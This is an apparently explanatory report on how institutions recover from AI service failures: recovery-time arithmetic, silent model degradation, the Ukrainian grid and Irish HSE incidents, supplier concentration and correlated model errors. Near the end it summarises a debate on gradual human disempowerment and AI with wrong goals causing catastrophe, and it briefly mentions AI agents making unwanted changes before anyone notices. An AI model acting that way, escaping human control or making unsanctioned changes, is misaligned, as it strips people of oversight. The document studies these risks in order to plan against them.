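A hospital can learn from a drill how much work its staff can do without AI, but not how long they would have to keep going. That depends on the recovery time, and one failure can have several recovery times, one for each level of service that might count as recovered. A benefits office might pay emergency claims again within an hour, handle all new claims within a day and need another month to clear the backlog.

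### Targets, limits and observations

Continuity plans contain several figures in hours or days, most of which are targets or limits rather than measurements. The recovery time objective is a target for how quickly to restore a service, as ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* explains. The maximum tolerable period of disruption is the longest a service can be down before the harm becomes unacceptable to the organisation. An impact tolerance is also a limit, but financial firms set it by the harm to customers and the financial system. The recovery time itself is how long the service actually takes to return, as recorded during a real failure or a drill.

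A benefits office might have these figures (all invented):

| Measure | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time objective | 24 hours | Target |
| Impact tolerance | 48 hours | Limit, based on harm to claimants |
| Maximum tolerable period of disruption | 72 hours | Limit, based on harm to the office |
| Recovery time in the last drill | 60 hours | Observation |

The office missed its target by 36 hours and exceeded its impact tolerance by 12 hours, but it stayed within the limit for its survival. Without the drill, it would have no evidence that it could meet any of the three figures in its plan.

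### Four ways to recover

An office that loses its AI can wait for the provider to repair it, move to another provider or return to a manual method. If too few people can still do the work, the office has to retrain staff. In every case, it has to detect the failure, decide what to do, switch to a working method and then clear its backlog.

| Recovery | Rough length | Detection | Decision | Changeover |
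|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider restores the service | Hours | Alarms or failed requests | Whether to wait | The provider makes the repair and the office checks the answers |
| Office moves to another provider | Days to months | The same | Which supplier to use, on what terms | Staff connect, adapt and test the new model |
| Staff return to a manual method | Hours if practised | The same | Who can order the switch | Staff find their forms, passwords and places |
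| Office rebuilds lost skills | Months to years | A failed drill or a failed fallback | Whom to train, and who will teach them | Training and supervised practice |

The lengths in the second and fourth rows are rough estimates. Documented outages support the first. For example, overlapping disruptions at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early September 2026 lasted two to three hours. A provider can take much longer to return if the cause is not a technical fault. A government order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for about 19 days.

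An office can move to another provider quickly only if it has prepared. It can save its prompts and past outputs, but Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that as far as he knew, it could not simply transfer login credentials or the state of a conversation to another model. It may also need the documents the old model used and the accounts that connected that model to other systems. An office that has already connected and tested a second model might switch within the hour. Otherwise it has to negotiate a contract, review the new supplier's security and check the model's answers before it can process a case.

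Rebuilding skills takes longest because few people can teach them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 staff each need six months of training, and only five colleagues can still do the work and teach it. If each teacher can train two people at a time, the office trains ten every six months and needs two years. If the first ten can teach as soon as they finish, there are fifteen teachers for the remaining 30 people, and the office needs only one year. An office with no teachers left can't start until it hires one. Teaching also takes time away from the teachers' own cases.

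The office can start several recoveries at once, and the service returns when the first one succeeds. The decision to start can therefore matter more than the speed of the changeover. If moving to another provider takes five days and managers first wait two days for a repair that never comes, the service returns on day seven instead of day five. Setting a maximum wait in advance would limit this delay, though the office would waste some work whenever the provider recovers first.

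### How a ten-hour outage becomes a 30-hour disruption

If work piles up during an outage, the disruption continues after the AI returns. In a hypothetical example, an office receives 100 cases an hour and loses its AI for ten hours. Its fallback handles 60 cases an hour, so 400 are waiting when the AI returns. The office can then handle 120 an hour, which leaves capacity for 20 backlogged cases an hour after new ones are handled. Clearing the backlog takes another 20 hours, so the disruption lasts 30 hours in total.

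In symbols, let D be the demand per hour, F the fallback capacity, C the capacity after restoration and T the length of the outage. Then

time to clear the backlog = (D − F) × T ÷ (C − D) = (100 − 60) × 10 ÷ (120 − 100) = 20 hours.

The result depends heavily on spare capacity. If the office could handle 140 cases an hour after the outage, it would clear the backlog in 10 hours. At 105 an hour it would need 80 hours, and at 100 it would never catch up. A better fallback would also shorten the disruption. If the office could handle 80 cases an hour during the outage, only 200 would be waiting when it ended, and the whole disruption would last 20 hours.

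Slow detection lengthens a disruption by more than the delay itself. Suppose nobody notices for the first two hours that the AI has stopped, and no cases get done in that time. The backlog reaches 520 cases, which take 26 hours to clear. The disruption now lasts 36 hours, although the AI is still unavailable for only ten.

Whether 30 hours is too long depends on what the office has promised. If it takes cases in order of arrival, the longest wait in the original example is four hours, for a case that arrives six hours into the outage. The office would meet a tolerance of four hours for each case's wait but exceed a tolerance of one day for returning to normal, so it should state which one it means.

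An AI system may be able to process 400 cases within minutes of returning. But if a member of staff has to approve each one, the office can clear its backlog only as fast as staff can approve cases, which might be no faster than before it had AI.

### Failures that don't interrupt the service

All these measures of recovery time start when someone detects the failure or when work stops, but silent degradation does not stop work. Shelby gives the example of a lender whose AI model scores credit applications. As the lender gradually moves into a new group of customers, the model's scores become miscalibrated for them, so that, for example, the applicants given a 5% risk of default no longer default about 5% of the time. The model still scores every application on time, so the failure never breaches a tolerance stated only in hours.

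Engineers use the term "grey failure" for a similar problem, in which part of a computer system keeps running but doesn't work properly. Shelby argues that AI makes grey failure normal instead of exceptional.

The harm can exceed that of an outage. Suppose the lender decides 500 applications a day and its accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. (These figures are invented, and they simplify calibration to right and wrong decisions.) After 60 days it has made 30,000 decisions, 3,000 more of them wrong than usual. A two-day outage would have delayed 1,000 applications and breached a one-day tolerance, whereas the drop in accuracy breaches no tolerance. The lender also doesn't know which decisions were wrong, and rechecking all 30,000 would take 100 days if its staff can do 300 a day.

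Carrying out Shelby's proposal to set a limit on inaccuracy in advance takes three things.

The lender first needs a correctness threshold. It might decide that the model has failed when it gets fewer than 90% of cases right.

It also needs test cases with known answers, which engineers call a canary set. Each day it could draw 200 of them from a large pool, mix them with real applications and compare the model's answers with the known ones. If the pass mark is 180 correct answers, a model that is still 95% accurate would fail by chance about once in 900 tests, while one that has fallen to 85% would fail about 97% of the time. With only 20 cases and a pass mark of 18, the 95% accurate model would fail about once in 13 tests, and the 85% accurate model would pass about 40% of the time.

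Finally, the lender needs a rule for declaring failure, or managers may argue for weeks over whether a bad result is a real problem. Under one possible rule, the duty manager would move decisions to the fallback the same day a test fails, and the clock for the impact tolerance would start at the last test the model passed. A tolerance set in hours would then work again. The lender would usually catch the drop within a day and have about 500 decisions to recheck instead of 30,000.

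Test cases can miss the failure in Shelby's example. If they all come from the lender's old customers, the model may still get 95% of them right while misjudging the new applicants. Shelby therefore also recommends monitoring the inputs, which would show that the applicants have changed. The lender then has to add cases from the new group, which is difficult because nobody knows yet which of these borrowers will repay. Until some of their loans have been repaid or defaulted, the lender may have to use the judgment of experienced credit officers as the known answer, which requires officers who can still judge an application without the model.

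Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when a firm reaches a model through a provider's interface, because the firm can't see inside the model and the provider may change the version without notice. The firm can still send test cases through the interface, since this only requires comparing answers. Because the model may change without notice, the firm has reason to run these tests every day, not only after the provider announces an update.

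The lender should use the same test before it returns a repaired model to use. An AI system can give different answers to the same input, so Yu recommends checking after a recovery that its outputs are as expected. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, adds that if attackers have tampered with a system's data, restoring the latest backup may restore the tampering too. AI agents, which act in other systems on their own, can also make many unwanted changes before anyone notices. Yu points out that staff then have to reverse those changes without undoing legitimate ones.

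### Ukraine's power companies return to manual control

Two well-documented computer failures, neither involving AI, provide actual recovery times. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how operators at one company saw their cursors move and open the breakers, the switches that disconnect a substation. The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations.

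They also tried to slow the recovery. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the American cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with company staff, the attackers erased files on some computers, disabled the devices that connected substations to the control rooms and scheduled backup power supplies to disconnect. Without remote control, engineers went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. An early account by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours.

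The companies took far longer to recover. Idaho National Laboratory found that they were still operating substations by hand more than two months later, so the manual method had to work every day during that time. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) recommends measuring a power cut by its scale and by the time until full restoration. Here, restoration took a few hours for customers' electricity and more than two months for the companies' normal operations.

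The return to manual control was quick partly because the equipment for it still existed. E&E News reports that the substations had kept their Soviet-era manual controls. SANS warned that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way. An institution that relies on AI faces the same risk if it has thrown away its old forms or rules, or if nobody remembers how to use them.

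The speed of the Ukrainian recovery is a poor guide to AI outages in other respects. Engineers restored power to an average of roughly 4,000 customers at each substation they visited, whereas a benefits officer working by hand settles one claim at a time. A well-practised office might start manual work within hours, as the engineers did, and still need weeks to clear its claims. The power cut also left no backlog, because nobody had to deliver the missing electricity later, while a benefits office has to decide every claim that arrived during the outage.

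The outage was also unusually easy to detect, because operators could watch the breakers open and customers suddenly lost power, whereas a lender with a miscalibrated model would have no such signal.

### Ireland's health service takes four months

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with about 130,000 staff and 54 acute hospitals. In May 2021, criminals attacked it with ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's data so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. The HSE commissioned a report from the consultancy PwC that has enough detail to date each part of the recovery.

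| Date in 2021 | Days since the attack | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 0 | Ransomware starts at 01:00; hospitals report it by 02:50; the HSE shuts down all its IT systems |
| 21 May | 7 | The HSE receives a working decryption key |
| 14 June | 31 | About 47% of servers decrypted and 51% of applications restored |
| 21 September | 130 | All servers and 1,075 of 1,087 applications recovered |
| 3 December | 203 | PwC reports that staff are still reconciling patient records |

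Staff reported the encryption in under two hours, but PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) found that the attackers had been inside the HSE's systems for eight weeks by then. Security software had detected some of their activity, and nobody at the HSE had investigated. An investigation might have prevented the outage.

The decision phase was also slow. The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not begin with the most urgent. It had planned for emergencies such as storms and pandemics, and had assumed that its infrastructure would keep working.

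Health workers switched to pen and paper immediately, but could not maintain normal service that way. More than half of the country's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments, and radiation treatment stopped at the HSE's five centres. According to PwC, services that already relied on paper records arguably coped best. PwC still argues for building resilience into the HSE's technology rather than staying with paper, and for planning how to work without any IT for up to several weeks.

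Changing back took most of the four months, even though the attackers released the decryption key after six days. One reason, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Report on the Accounts of the Public Services 2021* (2022), is that technicians had to load the decryption software onto each device before its users could have access again. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices. PwC thinks that without the key, recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer and some data might have been lost for good.

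Part of the backlog was records. Many patients who came in during the outage got temporary record numbers, and staff later had to match these with the patients' existing files and type in what colleagues had written by hand. Similarly, if caseworkers decide claims on paper during a week-long AI outage, someone has to enter those decisions before the restored system can use them, and that work uses up the spare capacity that would otherwise clear the queue.

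Repair would probably be quicker after an AI provider's outage than it was for the HSE, because a provider can restore its model for all customers at once, without a technician visiting each computer. Staff who lose only an AI model also keep their records, phones and email, which the Irish hospitals lost along with their clinical software. But a provider's customer has to wait for the repair, while the HSE could direct its own. The provider may also bring back a changed model that the customer has to test again, whereas the HSE got its old applications back.

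The Irish case may also overstate how well people would cope while an AI service was being restored. Doctors and nurses had lost patients' files and test results, but they could still examine patients and choose treatments because they had never relied on computers for those judgments. If a hospital had relied on AI for diagnosis for years, its staff might be unable to manage four months with pen and paper.

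## Provider diversity: when several suppliers are really one

A hospital whose staff could not manage for months with pen and paper might plan to switch to a second AI supplier instead. The plan fails if whatever stops the first supplier also stops the second, which can happen if both rent the same data centre or build on the same foundation model. An institution that measures its provider diversity by counting contracts can therefore overestimate it.

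### Counting suppliers by size

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the suppliers' squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 1 when one supplier has the whole market and close to 0 when many small ones divide it. If three AI providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of a sector's AI work (invented figures), the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Its reciprocal, 1 ÷ H, is the effective number of providers, which is the number of equal-sized providers that would give the same index. In this example it is 2.6.

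Now suppose the first two providers rent their computers from the same cloud company. A failure at that company would stop 80% of the work, so the two count as one provider in the index. The index rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the effective number of providers falls to 1.5, even though the sector still has three contracts.

### The layers beneath a product

The Financial Stability Board divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. It considers chips the most concentrated layer. A few companies also dominate cloud computing, where newcomers need huge investments and switching providers is expensive for customers. Concentration among applications varies by their purpose.

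The same arithmetic works for most of these layers. Suppose the three providers in the invented example sell finished applications, and the first and third build theirs on the same foundation model.

| Layer | What the three products share | Shares of the work | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Nothing | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Models | The first and third use one model | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
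| Cloud | The first and second use one cloud | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Chips | All three use one maker's chips | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Customers of the first product have no fully separate backup, because that product shares a model with one rival and a cloud with the other. The second and third products share only their chips, so they are the best pair, although they are the two smallest.

An average of the four rows would be hard to interpret because the layers fail at different speeds. A cloud failure stops a product within seconds. If a chip maker stopped deliveries, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and providers would feel the shortage over months as they failed to replace or add to them. The table omits training data because a finished model keeps running even if the data disappears, but shared data still matters because several models may learn the same mistakes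 from it.

One company can also supply several layers. The Financial Stability Board notes that global technology companies increasingly sell chips, cloud services and models together, at prices that can discourage customers from mixing suppliers. A bank that buys everything from one of them has a single point of failure at each layer.

A bank may not be able to fill in such a table itself, because most banks have no contract with the chip maker or with their provider's cloud company. A supervisor could do it by collecting each firm's list of suppliers and asking those suppliers about their own suppliers.

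### How concentrated finance already is

In surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA, firms name their main suppliers. The top three model companies made up 18% of the model providers named in 2022 and 44% in 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board. Lewis Silkin's figure for 2026 is 54%. The surveys are not strictly comparable, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. For 2024, the Bank of England also gives top-three shares of 73% for cloud providers and 33% for data providers.

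A top-three share doesn't determine the effective number of providers. If the leading three had 18% each and many tiny rivals split the rest, the index would be about 0.10 and the effective number about ten. If one company had nearly all of the 54%, the index would be about 0.29 and the effective number 3.4. Supervisors would need each provider's share to tell these cases apart. They would also need to know what firms use each provider for, because a firm that relies on a model for credit decisions and one that uses it for a newsletter may each list the provider once.

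Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of industry respondents worldwide used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The first two figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents used both. Many firms therefore already have a second model provider, though perhaps for different work. They have less choice of cloud provider, since the top three companies served more than 80% of the industry. OpenAI was also the most common provider among regulators, at 48%, so an OpenAI outage could leave supervisors without a tool just when the firms they supervise are in trouble.

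### One event that stops two providers

Suppose each of two providers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), which is less than an hour a year. But suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from common causes that stop both. Let p be the share of time that each provider is down and β the fraction of this downtime that they share. Then

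share of time both are down = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

That is about nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as much as if the failures were independent. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Estimating β requires knowing why providers fail.

Two of OpenAI's outages illustrate the difference. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 23 July 2026 a failure during network maintenance at an infrastructure company cut off traffic to and from one region. ChatGPT and other services began to recover after three and a half hours, but the infrastructure company's automatic defences against malicious traffic then disrupted the network again, and the incident lasted almost seven hours in total. Any rival that relied on the same network could have failed too. OpenAI traced the other outage to its own settings update, which did not work with one of its internal services, so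 a second provider would probably have been unaffected.

In Wu's registry, cloud failures caused 27% of the developer outages with a stated cause, which gives a starting point for β. If two providers used the same cloud for everything and it caused 27% of their downtime, both would be down at the same time about 0.28% of the time. This is a very rough estimate, because so few outages have a stated cause.

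### The morning of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The table combines times and causes from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Company | Disruption (Pacific time) | Cause given by the company |
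|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | About 6:30 to 10:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI | 7:43 to 8:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |

Nobody has established a common cause for all three, but Grok and Claude may have shared one. In May, Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's supercomputer in Memphis, and after its outage SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't said whether its own problem was related. Only some Claude models were affected, which would fit Anthropic losing one of the several sites it uses.

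A failure in Memphis would not explain the routing error at OpenAI. Some users suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, but OpenAI did not mention a surge in demand. ITPro found no sign of a failure at the large cloud companies, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally.

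The three outages may have overlapped partly by chance. If three providers were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. On 3 September they overlapped for at least 34 minutes. This is weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks, because people pick out such mornings after the event. Providers may also be more likely to fail during American working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes.

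For a customer, the timing of the outages mattered more than their cause. A firm that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup had trouble with both for nearly three hours. With ChatGPT as the backup, it would have had 80 minutes of normal service before some users lost access to ChatGPT too. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it attributed to Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed a full outage.

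A contract can make one AI supplier depend on a rival for computing capacity. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's deal, later extended to a second cluster, gives it more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity, and that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If a firm chose both Claude and Grok for diversity, SpaceX, which supplies Grok, could still end part of Claude's capacity within three months.

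### When suppliers are wrong together

On 3 September customers could see that the services had failed. Two models can also give the same wrong answer while both keep running, and a customer who compares them will find that they agree. An institution has to test for this separately, because it cannot tell whether two models make the same mistakes by checking whether they run on the same cloud.

Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile.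 Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Students who had never worked together had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

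| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Buying from a different company helped only a little. In the smaller set of models, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer just 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect. The researchers' estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. In the larger set, the company mattered slightly more than accuracy (7 points compared with about 5).

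Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. A customer who had bought one as a check on the other would have gained almost nothing.

These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much. In an invented example, two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases they both miss. If their errors are independent, they both miss about ten cases and give the same wrong answer in six, so comparing their answers exposes 94 of the first model's 100 errors. If they tend to fail on the same hard cases and both miss 50, they give the same wrong answer in 30, and the comparison exposes only 70.

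A benchmark with mistakes in its answer key can exaggerate how often models share errors, because two models that both give the right answer may both be marked wrong. These flawed questions account for a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong in its small test. The models also gave their shared wrong answers consistently, so a customer could not have spotted them by asking again.

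In the most recent result, from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so an office that replaced it with the vote would have paid for 15 models and got worse answers. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

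Forecasts can be scored by how far they miss, which allows a finer comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always missed together and in proportion. Earlier research on human forecasters found 0.1 to 0.3. When n forecasters of similar quality have an average error correlation of ρ, averaging their predictions is worth as much as averaging

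n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

Some of this correlation is harmless. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens, even if 30% was the best possible estimate. The human and model figures also come from different questions, so the actual gap between people and models may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

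Shared judgments can affect people even when every firm chooses its own model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, which was the same at every firm. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a much poorer chance at the other firms than if the models judged independently.

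### What makes a second supplier usable

A second supplier is useful only if the institution can move its work there within the service's impact tolerance. On 3 September, one of the few problems Google confirmed affected newly created API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A firm that signed up that morning might have been unable to connect while existing customers carried on. The safest precaution is to send the second supplier a small share of the real work every day, perhaps one case in twenty, so that staff notice an expired key or a changed setting before they need the backup.

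Saved copies of prompts and documents are not enough for switching to a backup model. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so staff have to adapt it and run the same test cases through both models. The backup can be worse than the main model as long as it meets the minimum service level. ITPro mentions temporarily offering fewer functions, which may make a weaker model adequate.

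Then there is the problem of everyone switching at once. Return to the sector whose providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the work, and suppose each can take on a quarter more than its normal load. If the smallest fails, the other two have just enough room for its customers. If the largest fails, the others can take only 12.5% of the sector's work, and the remaining 37.5% has nowhere to go. To replace a provider with share s, the survivors need spare capacity equal to

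s ÷ (1 − s)

of their normal load. That is 25% for a provider with a fifth of the market and 100% for one with half.

Providers may have little spare capacity for a rival's customers. HotHardware describes Claude users who kept reaching their usage limits before Anthropic rented the Memphis supercomputer, even without an influx from another provider. A firm that tests its switch when other firms are not switching too will not discover the shortage. It can pay its second supplier to reserve capacity, but that leaves less for other firms in a sector-wide failure.

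An institution can avoid the queue by using an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's learned parameters, so the institution can download a copy and run it on its own computers. No provider can then withdraw or change that copy without notice, and a suspension like the 19 days without Fable 5 would not affect it. The Financial Stability Board sees these models as a way to depend less on particular suppliers, and notes that small language models need far less computing power than large ones. In 2025, it also observed that closed models generally performed better. In July of that year, six of the top 25 models on one public ranking had open-source licences.

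Suppose a benefits office needs a model that completes at least 85% of cases to standard. Its main model completes 95% and an open-weight model completes 88% (invented figures), so the open-weight model is good enough as a backup. The office still has to buy enough computers to handle a full day's work, keep them ready and employ people who can run them. A flood or power cut in the building that houses these computers would stop the backup, so the office should not keep them next to the other systems it relies on.

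Running a model locally does less to prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues took the larger set of models they studied from a leaderboard of open models, and those models also gave the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. An office that fears its main model has become inaccurate should test the backup on the suspect cases before switching.

### The cost of more suppliers

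Each additional supplier brings another contract, security review and set of prompts to maintain. More companies hold the institution's data, and more models can change without notice, so staff have more test results to check every day. The Financial Stability Board warns that relying on too many providers can make a financial firm's systems so complex that they are hard to manage. A mistake in the software that routes work among suppliers could stop the service even when all the suppliers are running.

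The beta-factor model can help an institution decide when to stop adding suppliers. A service with one provider that is down 1% of the time loses its AI for about 88 hours a year. Adding a second provider that shares a tenth of that downtime cuts the loss to about 9.5 hours, assuming the switch is instant and always works. A third provider exposed to the same common causes saves only another 42 minutes. Keeping two providers but replacing the second with one that shares only a twentieth of the first one's downtime saves more than four hours.

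So an institution that wants more protection should usually look for a supplier on a different cloud, with a different model, before seeking a third contract. In the original example, shared events account for nearly nine of the 9.5 hours. Another provider exposed to the same events would not reduce those hours, but a rules engine or staff who can do the work by hand could keep the service running during them.

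## How dependence builds up and whether it can be reversed

A rules engine or a practised team costs money every year, and an institution can lose either through a series of decisions that each looked sensible.

### Sensible decisions that add up

An imaginary office must settle 600 cases a day and could settle 800 without AI. One manager stops replacing junior staff who leave, which lowers this fallback capacity by 80 cases a day. Another switches off the old case software, which lowers it by 90, and a third cancels the monthly practice sessions, which lowers it by 70. Each manager can show that their decision alone would leave fallback capacity above 700. Together, the decisions reduce it to 560, below the 600 the office needs, so the office now depends on its AI without anyone having decided that it should.

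In a British government trial cited by Social Europe, an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. A manager can report this saving at once, while any loss of capacity shows up later and becomes someone else's problem. Suppose a fallback costs £200,000 a year, and each year there is a 10% chance of a failure that would cost £3 million without it. The fallback is worth keeping because it prevents an average loss of £300,000 a year. But a manager who cuts it and leaves after three years has a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing no failure, and can then claim to have saved £600,000.

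*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this choice for a firm whose worker is less productive than its AI. Giving the worker more to do lowers output now but preserves skill that the firm will need when the AI fails. A firm that considers only current output would leave all the work to the AI.

Junior posts often disappear first because, as Social Europe argues, AI most easily matches the work of junior staff. An office that stops hiring juniors keeps the same number of experts for years. If a junior takes eight years to become an expert, the shortage starts in the ninth year, and an office that resumes hiring then won't have its first new expert until the seventeenth year. Old software also gets harder to bring back over time, and may need only a restart after a month but a rebuild after three years of changes in the law.

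Competition makes it harder for one firm to hold back from automating. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes peer pressure on firms to automate before their rivals do, and uses the term "institutional debt" for the costs they put off. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in a skill before AI can replace it. A student who expects AI to take over translation within five years has little reason to spend four years learning it. If enough students think this way, translation agencies will run short of translators and need AI even if it is worse than the students expected.

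Managers who judge by output may not notice the loss of skill. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarises a model by Bondi and Johnson, who find that standard productivity figures can overstate AI's long-term benefit because they leave out changes in workers' skills. Individuals can easily miss the problem too. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient even though together they erode the skill.

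### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a larger consequence of the same process. They argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate people and grant them rights, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did this work, governments would lose much of that reason, and people without wages would have less influence as consumers.

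Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of human control in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. They conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The dependency measures in earlier sections show how much institutions need AI, but this argument is about how much they need people. An agency with a full reserve of trained clerks does not depend on AI, but it may not need the clerks on an ordinary day either.

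The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can act more independently of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, from Stanford University's research centre CDDRL, reports a related argument that autocracy is more likely when the state controls most economic resources. People who rely on the state for a job or benefits risk a great deal by opposing it.

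*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong at least for Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. The rentier states provide better evidence of citizens losing political influence than of citizens becoming poor. They are also an incomplete test, because even an oil-rich government needs human officials and soldiers.

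*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the likely result is a few people gaining power rather than everyone losing it. If wages disappeared, it says, income would go to the human owners of capital, and governments could tax it. It argues that the leaders of the main states and AI companies would probably not let themselves lose control if they had AI that served them faithfully. Its guess is that such a loss of control is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI shared their aims and decided better than they do.

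Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that property and taxation both rely on the state, so people without wages would need the state's goodwill even more than they do now. The critic answers that property already relies entirely on the state. Another participant points out that someone who loses their savings today can still work. Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power would keep real power, giving the example of Britain, where the tax authority collects money in the king's name but the king has little say in how it is spent. One commenter objects that British kings lost their power through rebellion and execution, which is closer to a violent takeover than a gradual loss.

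Kulveit and the critic also disagree about whether to act now. The critic thinks a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have AI to help them solve it. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit objects that companies and governments will build that AI after weaker AI has already changed their incentives. Waiting is safe only if people notice the problem while they can still reverse it.

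### A model of skill and delegation

Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether there are tipping points beyond which people can't easily recover their influence. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim to have found one for skill. Their model follows two quantities over time. H is people's skill without AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. The equation for skill is

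dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The left side is the rate at which skill changes. The first term on the right is learning, which happens at rate α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach full competence. The small constant ε, 0.01 in the paper, lets people with no skill start to learn. The last term is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation.

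The equation for delegation is

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄.

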